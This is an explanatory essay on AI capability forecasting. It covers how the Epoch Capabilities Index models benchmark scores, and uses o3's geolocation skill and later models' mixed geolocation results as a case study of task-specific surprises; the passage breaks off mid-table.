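# Surprise in AI capability forecasting: do general trends predict results on specific tasks?

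## General capability, specific tasks and what counts as a surprise

AI capability forecasting means estimating what future AI models will be able to do, and by when. Most of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare models. Scores on many different benchmarks have tended to rise together and at a fairly regular pace, but progress on individual abilities has been less regular. The standard example is geolocation, which means working out from a photograph where it was taken. In April 2025, within days of OpenAI's release of its model o3, people found that it was very good at geolocation, which few had expected.

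A forecaster could have been about right on the general trend and still have had nothing useful to say about photographs. Whether that counts against the forecaster or the trend depends on how closely performance on a single task follows general progress, and on what we mean by a surprise.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

General capability is what a model's scores on many different tests have in common, summarised as one number. A widely used version of that number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes and updates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and they assume that

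expected score = σ(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post that uses this formula as a toy model, explains why. If all the questions are equally hard, scores change sharply with capability near that level and hardly at all elsewhere, while scores on a mixed test change gradually over a wide range.

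Nobody can observe C, D or a directly, so the researchers infer them from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models score badly on it. These definitions are circular, but the circularity is harmless. Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the program can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

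The fitted capabilities of the best models rise in a roughly straight line over time. The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so this trend is not an assumption of the method.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a set of common-sense language puzzles called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The published index instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now fits the same formula by Bayesian methods, which give each model a range of plausible values as well as a central one. Values change when new data come in. For example, Epoch AI put o3 at about 144 in one edition and at 147 in a later one. On the later scale, the best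 models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### How steady progress produces a jump

For example, two tasks might both have slope 1, with difficulties of 3 and 7, while general capability rises two units at a time.

| General capability C | Score on the easier task (D = 3) | Score on the harder task (D = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 73% | 5% |
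| 6 | 95% | 27% |

On the easier task, C − D rises in equal steps from −3 to −1 to 1, and the score rises from 5% to 27% to 73%. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect 49% next. On the harder task, the same three models' scores barely change, although its curve is the same one shifted four units of capability higher. The gains differ because, at a score p, one more unit of capability adds about a × p × (1 − p) to the score. With slope a = 1, that is 25 percentage points at the middle of the curve and less than 5 near the bottom.

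Measured slopes differ considerably between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems, slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles, slope 0.21). A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Tests of a narrow skill, whose items all demand much the same thing, should have slopes closer to ARC-AGI's than to WeirdML's.

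The pattern also appears in actual scores. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics contest, Epoch AI lists GPT-4o (index 129) at 6%, o3-mini on its high setting (140) at 77% and GPT-5 on its medium setting (150) at 87%. The score rose 71 percentage points over the first 11 index points, but only 10 percentage points over the next 10. On the much harder FrontierMath, the same three models scored 0%, 11% and 25%.

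However, models do not sit exactly on the curve. The task residual is the gap between a model's score on a task and the score its general capability predicts. Six models in the same list have practically the same index value (136.2 to 136.5), but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME range from 22% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning) to 51% (a smaller model that DeepSeek derived from its reasoning model R1).

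Some residuals differ by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, a geolocation benchmark from March 2025, while several of Anthropic's Claude models scored lower. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Another way to express a residual is in index points. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimating capability from scores in one domain, such as mathematics. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does mathematics as well as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160.

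The size of a residual in percentage points is a poor guide to how specialised the model is. With slope 1, an advantage worth one unit of capability raises a score of 5% to 12%, but raises a score of 27% to 50%. A modest specialisation can therefore produce a large residual on a task where scores were about to rise anyway. Published residuals also tend to understate forecasting error when the task was among the benchmarks used in the fit, because its scores helped determine the curve, which they could not have done for someone predicting in advance.

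### Two kinds of surprise

An event can be called a surprise either because somebody had given it a low probability or because nobody had thought to forecast it.

If a forecaster gave an event probability p, the surprise when it happens can be measured by its surprisal, a quantity from information theory equal to −log₂ p bits. An event given one chance in sixteen has a surprisal of 4 bits, the same as four heads in a row from a fair coin. An event the forecaster considered certain has a surprisal of zero. A single high surprisal does not show that the forecast was bad, because a forecaster who gives one chance in sixteen to each of 160 events should expect about ten of them to happen.

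If nobody stated a probability beforehand, surprise can't be calculated from its logarithm. It is hard to judge afterwards what a sensible person would have said, because everyone already knows the result. A missing forecast also needs a different fix from a bad one, since the forecaster has to consider more tasks rather than assign better probabilities. Forecasters could have considered geolocation, because GeoBench came out several weeks before o3.

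### Three questions that run together

Much of the argument over surprising abilities mixes up whether performance will jump on at least one task, whether it will jump on a particular task, and when people will notice.

The difference between the first two is large. Suppose a forecaster watches forty tasks and gives each a 5% chance of a jump with the next model. If the jumps are independent, the chance that at least one task jumps is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. "Some task will jump" then carries a surprisal of 0.2 bits when it comes true, and "this task will jump" carries 4.3. (Independence is generous. If general progress drives many jumps at once, they will bunch, and the 87% falls, though the expected number stays at two.)

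To predict whether scores on a particular task will jump, a forecaster needs the next model's general capability, the task's difficulty and slope, and some idea of the residual. The difficulty and slope are hardest to estimate before scores rise, which is when the estimates would be most useful. Imagine two tasks on which today's model scores 5%, one with slope 1 and one with slope 0.5. After three more units of general progress, the expected scores are 51% and 19%, but a forecaster can't tell the tasks apart from today's score alone. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own estimates. Most scores on the newest benchmarks lie on the flat bottom of the curve, so the fitted difficulties are very uncertain and probably too high. Human intuition about what is hard is not a reliable substitute. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which attempts to extend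 the index to several skills, points to benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for models.

When people notice a capability depends on the model, on who tries the task, and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that users put into bringing out what a model can do. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and it could work out where photographs were taken as well then as it could after users had tried it and spread the word. Two forecasters could therefore have given different dates and both been right, if one was predicting when a model would have this ability and the other when the public would be talking about it.

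### The missing unit

The discussion of "steady general progress" so far has assumed that AI capability can be measured in reliable units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure has such units. People want an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Epoch AI makes a similar claim for its index, saying that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

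Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the logistic curve, which the researchers chose. With a slope of 1, the curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Other curves would divide up the same scores differently. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

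Lewis acknowledges that this is a small problem by itself. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a different curve would not change the broad picture. His more serious objection concerns the benchmarks. The fit assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only by a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the data determine capability only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning that any stretching or compressing of the scale that keeps the models in order fits the data equally well. Benchmark designers also write new tests to tell current models apart, so the measure changes as the models improve. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

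Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four metrics show faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 would give, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration is an artefact of giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, and it is, because steeper benchmarks and faster progress could both be real.

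The choice of axis can change how a trend looks far more than the choice of curve. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Epoch AI noted when the index came out that 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of that horizon, so a straight line on the index is an exponential curve in time horizon. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so anyone who takes minutes as the true unit must hold that this one version step was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

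The choice of units for general capability is only a limited problem for someone forecasting single tasks. Rescaling the capability axis in the table above could make the easier task climb in equal steps, and general capability would then have surged instead. But no rescaling can make both tasks climb in equal steps. As C goes from 2 to 4, the easier task gains 46 points and the harder one about 4; as C goes from 4 to 6, each gains 22. So a claim that one task jumped while general capability rose steadily depends partly on Epoch's choice of units, but a claim that one task jumped while another stood still does not.

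## The discovery of o3's geolocation skill and later tests of it

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a photograph of a beach and asked where it was. The model correctly named Marina State Beach, near Monterey, California. Her test imitated GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a random Google Street View image was taken.

o3's explanation made the result harder to believe. It mentioned tan sand, medium surf, an American-looking kite and the overcast skies of a Californian winter, which would fit a great many beaches. Some people suspected that o3 had read coordinates stored in the image file, remembered where Piper lived from earlier conversations, or traced her internet address.

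### Alexander's photographs

In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to rule these out. He pasted screenshots into a drawing program and saved them again to remove the metadata, and he flipped each picture left to right to make it harder to match with Street View. The first picture came from Street View, but the rest were old photographs of his own that were not online. Only one showed a place within a thousand miles of where he was.

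Piper also gave Alexander a long prompt, which she believed improved o3's accuracy significantly. It told the model to list what it could see before interpreting any of it, to name exactly five candidate regions, with the first and last at least 160 km apart, and to look for evidence against its leading candidate. The errors below are rough straight-line distances, since Alexander gave a figure only for the plain.

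| Photograph | True location | o3's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | West of Muleshoe, Texas | 180 km |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | A few km |
| Student's dormitory room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio | 3,400 km |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest | 3,000 km |
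| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi, India | 1,800 km |
| Bonus picture: the house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | 850 km |

Two of the six guesses were remarkable, and some of the misses were partly right. o3 correctly placed one photograph in the Llano Estacado, a plain of about 300 by 100 miles, before Alexander pressed it for a specific point. For the dormitory photograph, it offered Columbus only as an example of a large American campus, but it dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken it around 2005.

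The Mekong was o3's fourth guess for the brown water, with a probability of about 10%. o3 ranked it lower because upstream dams have recently made the water clearer. Alexander's photograph was from 2008. When he gave o3 the year in a new session, it ranked the Mekong first but chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, far downstream of the actual location.

o3 did worse on the photo of the house than on the photo of the plain, even though the house photo showed far more. It gave a 70% probability to the Minneapolis area and about 10% to Michigan or Ontario. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street o3 had named and found that it looked uncannily like his old neighbourhood.

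Readers disputed o3's success in Nepal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader pointed out that a person who plants a flag on high, stony ground is quite likely to be near Everest, and that Everest Base Camp is about 3 km from Gorak Shep. o3 gave its coordinates to a hundredth of a degree, which is too coarse to distinguish the base camp from the trail where Alexander had stood, though it did mention the trail in its written reasoning.

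Alexander therefore tried bare pictures of other mountains. o3 recognised the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It mistook a close-up of Mount Olympus for a limestone path in the American Midwest, and its next four guesses were also wrong. When Alexander showed it the whole photograph, its first guess was Mont Ventoux in France and its third was Olympus.

### The match against Patterson

GeoGuessr gives up to 5,000 points a round. The company does not publish the rule, but Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, use a formula that players and researchers have worked out. On the world map it comes to

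score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492),

where d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true place. A guess 100 km off earns about 4,680 points, and one 1,000 km off about 2,560.

Sam Patterson, a player ranked Master I, just below the game's top division, played o3 over five rounds. Simon Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, reports that o3 won narrowly. It guessed closer in only two rounds, but won those by larger margins. HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge* gives the totals as 23,179 for o3 and 22,054 for Patterson. Under the scoring formula, a player would get these totals by missing by about 113 km and 187 km, respectively, in every round. Five rounds are very few, though, and a single guess that is 400 km off loses more points than the 1,125 that separated the players.

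Patterson judged o3 to be at Master I level or better, based on about twenty rounds. Hasnain (2025) quotes this conclusion in a post also called *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. o3 was slower than Patterson, often taking more than four minutes when he usually took less than two. It could also search the web, and did so in two of the five rounds of the match.

Alexander instead complained that the pictures were too easy. About half contained signs with place names, and he often guessed within 10 to 50 miles of the right location without any training. On pictures like these, the result depends largely on who clicks closest to the exact spot.

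Patterson also tested the suspicion about metadata directly. He put false coordinates into an image file and reminded o3 that it could read them. The coordinates pointed to the suburbs of Bangkok, but the photograph showed a coffee-growing area in the Andes. o3 detected the mismatch and disregarded the coordinates.

That is good evidence that o3 was not simply copying coordinates, but Bangkok was an easy false location to detect. *GeoContext* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models received a location hint 0.5 to 6 km from the true place. At sites without legible clues, when the hint was up to 3 km off, the typical answer was exactly as far from the true place as the hint was, as would happen if the models just repeated the hint. At sites with legible clues, when the hint was 3 to 6 km off, the median error was only 24% of the hint's error.

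### Readers' results

Alexander's readers had mixed results. One tried five photographs, and o3 located one exactly and named the right country for another. It put two others in the wrong part of the Mediterranean and mistook a landscape in Kyrgyzstan for one in Colorado. Another reader used unpublished photographs of streets in Siberia. o3 seemed to recognise Russia mainly from Russian writing or a flag, and even when it got the country right, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off.

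The most thorough of these tests came from a reader called Disordered Fermion, who ran ten photographs in separate sessions, with the metadata removed and Piper's prompt. The errors fall into clumps:

| Error | Photographs |
|---|---|
| About 3 km or less | Jerusalem; a resort in Costa Rica; Fort Frederick in Maryland; a car factory in Detroit |
| 230 to 760 km | Gatlinburg, Tennessee; a mountain in West Virginia; College Park, Maryland |
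| 3,800 to 10,500 km | An amusement park in New Jersey; Buffalo, New York; central Illinois |

The median error is about 255 km, which describes hardly any of the ten. o3 either knew the place or was somewhere between vaguely right and lost. (It put central Illinois in Japan.)

Fermion concluded that o3 did best on tourist destinations, which people photograph often. Alexander looked through many other tests and thought this was the most useful rule of thumb. It fits his own photographs fairly well, since the trail near Everest and the Californian beach attract many visitors and his old house in Michigan does not. It also fits a test by the German news site heise online. The site's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* reports that o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released alongside o3, immediately recognised a striking view of a mountain and a lake, though the tests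 as a whole were only partly successful.

But nobody decided in advance which places counted as touristy, and the rule has exceptions. One is the amusement park, which o3 placed in California even though many visitors take photos there. Another is the plain near Amistad, which hardly anyone goes to photograph.

### What was already known

Computers had been able to geolocate photographs for years. In 2016 Google researchers introduced PlaNet, a neural network that treated geolocation as classification. Mao and colleagues explain that such systems divide the world into cells and choose the cell a photograph most probably belongs to. In 2023 a Stanford group introduced PIGEON, which combined this kind of training with prior geographical information and beat a professional player, Trevor Rainbolt, in a match. The computer scientist Daniel Kang cited this in reply to Alexander as a reason not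 to make much of o3.

The specialised systems improved steadily on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 photographs. *SpotAgent* (2026) lists a 2017 method that placed 19.4% of them within 25 km of their true locations, while PIGEON placed 36.7%.

o3 differed in being a general model that nobody had advertised as a geolocator, but even for general models the skill was not new. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had already raised the question in 2023. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes the researcher Alan Ritter on OpenAI's position at the time, which was that the model could recognise a city or a famous monument but was otherwise not good at geolocation. Ritter says that he and his colleagues found otherwise.

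A commenter on Astral Codex Ten claimed that GPT-4o could already do everything Alexander had described. The commenter's team had tested GPT-4V and its successor GPT-4o on GeoGuessr in 2024, and accuracy rose when the team asked the model not to write out its reasoning. If the commenter is right, o3's long reasoning may have helped less than it seemed to.

o3 was not first in the existing rankings either. On GeoBench, Google's Gemini was ahead of it, and the AI models were about level with human professionals. On DeepGuessr, a similar public test, OpenAI's older model o1 came first, with Gemini and o3 close behind. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason at length before answering, were nearly as good.

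Small score differences on such tables mean little. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, most models were tested on 100 images from the main map, but some of the expensive ones were tested on as few as 20. Still, someone who consulted both tables in April 2025 would have concluded that several models could geolocate about as well as o3.

The investigative group Bellingcat had tested AI models on geolocation before o3 came out. On 26 April, ten days after o3's release, Willison (2025) quoted the group's founder, Eliot Higgins, as saying that the latest models had "improved dramatically" at geolocation since the group's last tests in 2023.

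### Goedecke's 200 photographs

For a year, nearly all the public evidence about Piper's prompt was anecdotal. In 2026 the software engineer Sean Goedecke compared it with a plain prompt in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. He collected 200 photographs from Wikimedia Commons, iNaturalist (a site for sightings of plants and animals) and Geograph, which covers Britain and Ireland. Most were ordinary outdoor scenes, and twelve were indoors. He ran o3 on all of them with both prompts, then ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with the plain one. The work took about six hours and cost $15.

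| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83 km | 29% | 54.5% | 88% |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 29.5% | 49.5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163 km | 13% | 37% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 157 km | 19.5% | 38.5% | 80.5% |

Piper built her prompt by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the error, then adding the answer to the prompt. Goedecke points out that models will readily make up explanations of their own reasoning and agree that a change has helped. His results give no sign that Piper's prompt helped, and they are only weak evidence that it did harm. The gap between the two prompts at 100 km is five percentage points, which is about one standard error, and at 25 km their results differ by one photograph.

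Letting a model look around more seems to help, although giving it more instructions did not. *Learning to Wander* (2026) describes a method that lets a model move through linked panoramas and reason about what to look at next. The method reduced o3's average error by 138.5 km, and o3 gained more at street level than any other model tested.

The difference between o3 and its successors is harder to attribute to chance. At 100 km, o3 leads GPT-5.5 by 16 percentage points, which is more than three standard errors. That calculation doesn't account for the fact that both models were tested on the same photographs, which should make the comparison more precise.

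General capability rose over the same interval. In Epoch AI's 2026 table, o3 scores 147.1 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scores 158.6. The 11.5-point difference is about ten months of progress at the recent rate.

To see how large the discrepancy is, suppose that the share of photographs placed within 100 km follows the logistic curve with a slope of 0.08, like the less steep of the two benchmarks compared in the previous section. Since o3 placed 54.5% of photographs within that distance, GPT-5.5, which is 11.5 points higher, should place about 75%. It placed 38.5%, which the curve predicts for a model about 8 points below o3. The slope is a guess, but with any positive slope, the curve predicts a higher share for GPT-5.5 than for o3.

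Some of the fall could be a selection effect. If people only test o3 on photographs because it was unusually good at them, a successor with normal skill will look like a step back. For this to explain the whole fall, assuming the same slope, o3 would have had to geolocate like a model nearly 20 index points higher. That is hard to believe, because rivals of similar general capability did as well as o3 or better on GeoBench and DeepGuessr.

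Goedecke's test has several weaknesses. One person designed it and ran each combination of model and prompt once. The photographs were public, so they may have been in the models' training data. He answers that the models would have done better if that data had paired the pictures with their locations, and that the pictures remain useful for comparing prompts. They are less useful for comparing models, because o3 and GPT-5.5 had different training data, and one set may have included more of the pictures.

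One of his three sources covers only Britain and Ireland, so the figures don't measure worldwide skill. His post also doesn't give the reasoning settings for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. With the plain prompt, o3 sometimes took five minutes on a photograph. If the newer models took much less time, part of the decline would be due to a setting that a user could change.

### Other evidence of a decline

Bellingcat had found something similar a year earlier, in June 2025, when it tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs and compared them with Google Lens, an image-search tool. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the rest did worse. The best was o4-mini-high, a version of o4-mini set to reason for longer.

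Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with newer models, leaving out five photographs it had published in the meantime. It scored each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's report, calls GPT-5 "a considerable downgrade" from o4-mini-high, even in its slower Thinking and Pro modes. For example, o4-mini-high had correctly identified a city street with skyscrapers behind it, but GPT-5 Thinking placed the same street in the wrong country.

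Google's AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, did best in this second round. It was the only system to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Older models had mostly identified the Netherlands correctly but picked Scheveningen, which also has a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro picked France.

Bellingcat used only twenty holiday photographs and ran its test through the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI controls much of how a model runs. But it found a change in the same direction as Goedecke did, using different images, testers and scoring methods.

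The website *GeoGuessBench*, which has no named author, provides another direct comparison. On its street-level panoramas, o3 averaged 4,671 points out of 5,000, GPT-4o 4,275 and GPT-5.2 4,036. The averages exclude replies that the site's program could not read. Reasoning models such as o3 produced more of these replies, so o3's average may come from a slightly easier set of panoramas. At best, the results slightly strengthen the evidence from the other two comparisons.

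Academic benchmarks neither confirm the decline nor clearly contradict it, partly because they seldom include both o3 and its successors. The closest is *ERGeoBench* (2026), which compared o1, GPT-4o and GPT-5. On single views, o1 scored 65.6, GPT-5 64.1 and GPT-4o 62.0. On full panoramas, GPT-5 led both by only about a point.

On the same benchmark, GPT-5's geolocation score hardly changed from GPT-4o's, but its scores for other visual skills rose far more. It scored 64.9 for spatial awareness, compared with 43.9 for GPT-4o, and 54.0 for common sense, compared with 42.4. This contrast is milder than Goedecke's and comes from a single set of tests.

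*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 placed 37.8% of the photographs in Im2GPS3k within 25 km, about the same as PIGEON in 2023. Within 200 km, GPT-5.2 placed 48.8% and PIGEON 53.8%. The two systems' results come from different research groups, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model, at best matched a specialised system more than two years older.

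### Gemini, Claude and the problem of missing answers

Models from other companies have also done very well. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports a median error of 5 km for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), which studies geolocation as a threat to privacy, Gemini 3 Flash placed 58.5% of photographs within 25 km of their true location, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini placed 48.4%.

On Im2GPS3k, however, Gemini 3 Flash placed only 20.7% of photos within 25 km of the correct location and 29.2% within 2,000 km. These figures are strangely close, because a model that was simply bad at geolocation would place many photos in the right part of the world but the wrong city. Gemini 3 Flash was usually either within 25 km or more than 2,000 km off, which looks more like missing or unreadable answers than poor guesses.

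Mao and colleagues tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View, where a model could turn, zoom and move along the road for up to 40 steps before giving coordinates. The test includes 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world finals. Models gave no answer in nearly half of these rounds, which counted as a score of zero.

| Model | Score in the finals rounds | Score when it answered | Zero scores, all locations |
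|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,570 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,923 | 4,019 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,578 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 4,937 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 4,987 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 524 | 4,401 | 77% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very low in the first column and almost perfectly in the second. But it answered only 5 of the 42 rounds, and those may have been easy. For this reason, Mao and colleagues warn that the second column is only a diagnostic.

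GPT-5.2 usually replied that it did not know, which the instructions allowed, even though any guess would have scored more than zero. GPT-5.5's zeros came from running out of steps, and when the researchers allowed 80 steps instead of 40, its score in the finals rounds rose from 3,815 to 4,407. That single setting turns a small decline from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 into a clear improvement on GPT-5.4's 40-step score. (Mao and colleagues did not try GPT-5.4 with 80 steps, but it hardly ever ran out.)

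A step limit is unlikely to explain Goedecke's result, since he gave each model one photograph and nothing to explore. But the example is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model has lost an ability. Mao and colleagues tested neither o3 nor any GPT-6 model, so their results cannot show whether OpenAI's newest models have caught up with o3.

Anthropic's models improved on this test, from 3,024 in the finals rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4,352 for Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from answering more often, since the two models averaged about the same score in the rounds each one answered.

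No model matched the human finalists. The better of the two players' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to missing by 70 km in every round. The conditions were not equal, since the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had many steps but no map. Opus 4.8 came closer, with 4,646 points, when it could not move and had to answer from the first panorama.

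Whether the models count as superhuman depends heavily on which humans they are compared with. In *GeoAgent*, the human reference had a median error of 996 km, worse than every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at 688 km.

A model can do well at one task and poorly at a closely related one. Mao and colleagues asked models to give coordinates and also to find, read or count objects a short way down the road. Across the 23 models, the rank correlation between the two tasks was only 0.39, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.69. GPT-5.4 came third at giving coordinates for the 80 locations the researchers chose themselves, but tied for eighteenth at finding objects.

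The differences between developers have also varied from test to test. On GeoBench, Gemini scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. On Mao and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 took the first two places for coordinates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to last because it so rarely gave an answer. A forecaster extending the GeoBench pattern would have expected Gemini near the top and Claude further down.

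## Four explanations of the surprise

By April 2025, public rankings showed that several AI models were good at geolocation, but o3's results still astonished people. Perhaps they had failed to apply the general trend, or perhaps nobody can predict single abilities. Daniel Kang argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on the task. A fourth explanation is that most people watching did not know how well experts play GeoGuessr and had never tried the task on earlier models.

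### The general trend was warning enough

If scores on most tests rise together, a more capable model should do better on almost any task, including tasks nobody has thought to test. On this view, o3 was bound to be unexpectedly good at something, and geolocation was a plausible candidate.

The best support comes from research that reduces many scores to a few numbers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open language models on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first combination was roughly an average of all the tests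 and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, and Ruan and colleagues interpret them as general capability, reasoning and programming.

They then used these three numbers to predict scores on harder tasks. In most of their experiments the formula comes to

expected score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three capabilities, each β is the weight of that capability in the task, and α reflects how easy the task is. This is Epoch AI's formula with three capabilities instead of one.

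Ruan and colleagues normally estimated the weights for a task using 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had described as emergent. The predictions were accurate, even though many of the smaller models did little better than chance. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024 and reported four months later that the formulas had also worked on 20 newer models.

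Ho and colleagues report similar success with a single-number index. On average, the index accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. Epoch AI publishes curves that forecasters can use to convert any index value into an expected score on each benchmark.

Neither group claims that its results made o3's geolocation predictable. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and they cite GeoBench as one benchmark that their index predicts badly. Ruan and colleagues' eight tests contained no photographs, and the group already had weaker models' scores on every task it predicted.

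Weak evidence suggests that geolocation ability correlates with general capability. The forum post *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* groups 27 measures by whether the same models do well on them. Three grouping methods put GeoBench in the same group as the ECI itself, two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of doctoral-level science questions. According to the post, this may be noise, since some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common.

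A forecaster who relied on the trend in early 2025 would have expected o3 to be a little better than o1 at geolocation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain about 0.55 a year. GPT-4o is at 1.77, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51 (o1 and o3 on high settings), so o3 is about five months of progress ahead of o1. On a task where o1 scored 50%, o3 should score about 56% if the slope is 1 and 76% if it is 5.

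On DeepGuessr, o1 scored slightly higher than o3, and GPT-4o was not far behind. The trend was broadly right to suggest that o3 would be good at this, but mainly because o1 and GPT-4o already were. A forecaster would have needed their scores as a starting point, and the trend would have added little to them.

### General progress is predictable, but specific abilities are not

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, argued that both halves of this statement are true. The paper discusses models that learn by predicting text. The average error in those predictions, called the loss, falls very regularly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count measures its size). Each doubling of all three lowers the loss by roughly the same proportion. Models with a lower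 loss also tend to do better on average across many tasks.

But a single task is only a "tiny slice of a model's output probability distribution", so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. Suppose one word in a million in the text completes a sum, and a model learns to predict all of these words correctly, cutting its loss on them from 5 to 0. Its average loss falls by 0.000005, too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

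They give three examples.

| Task and models | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
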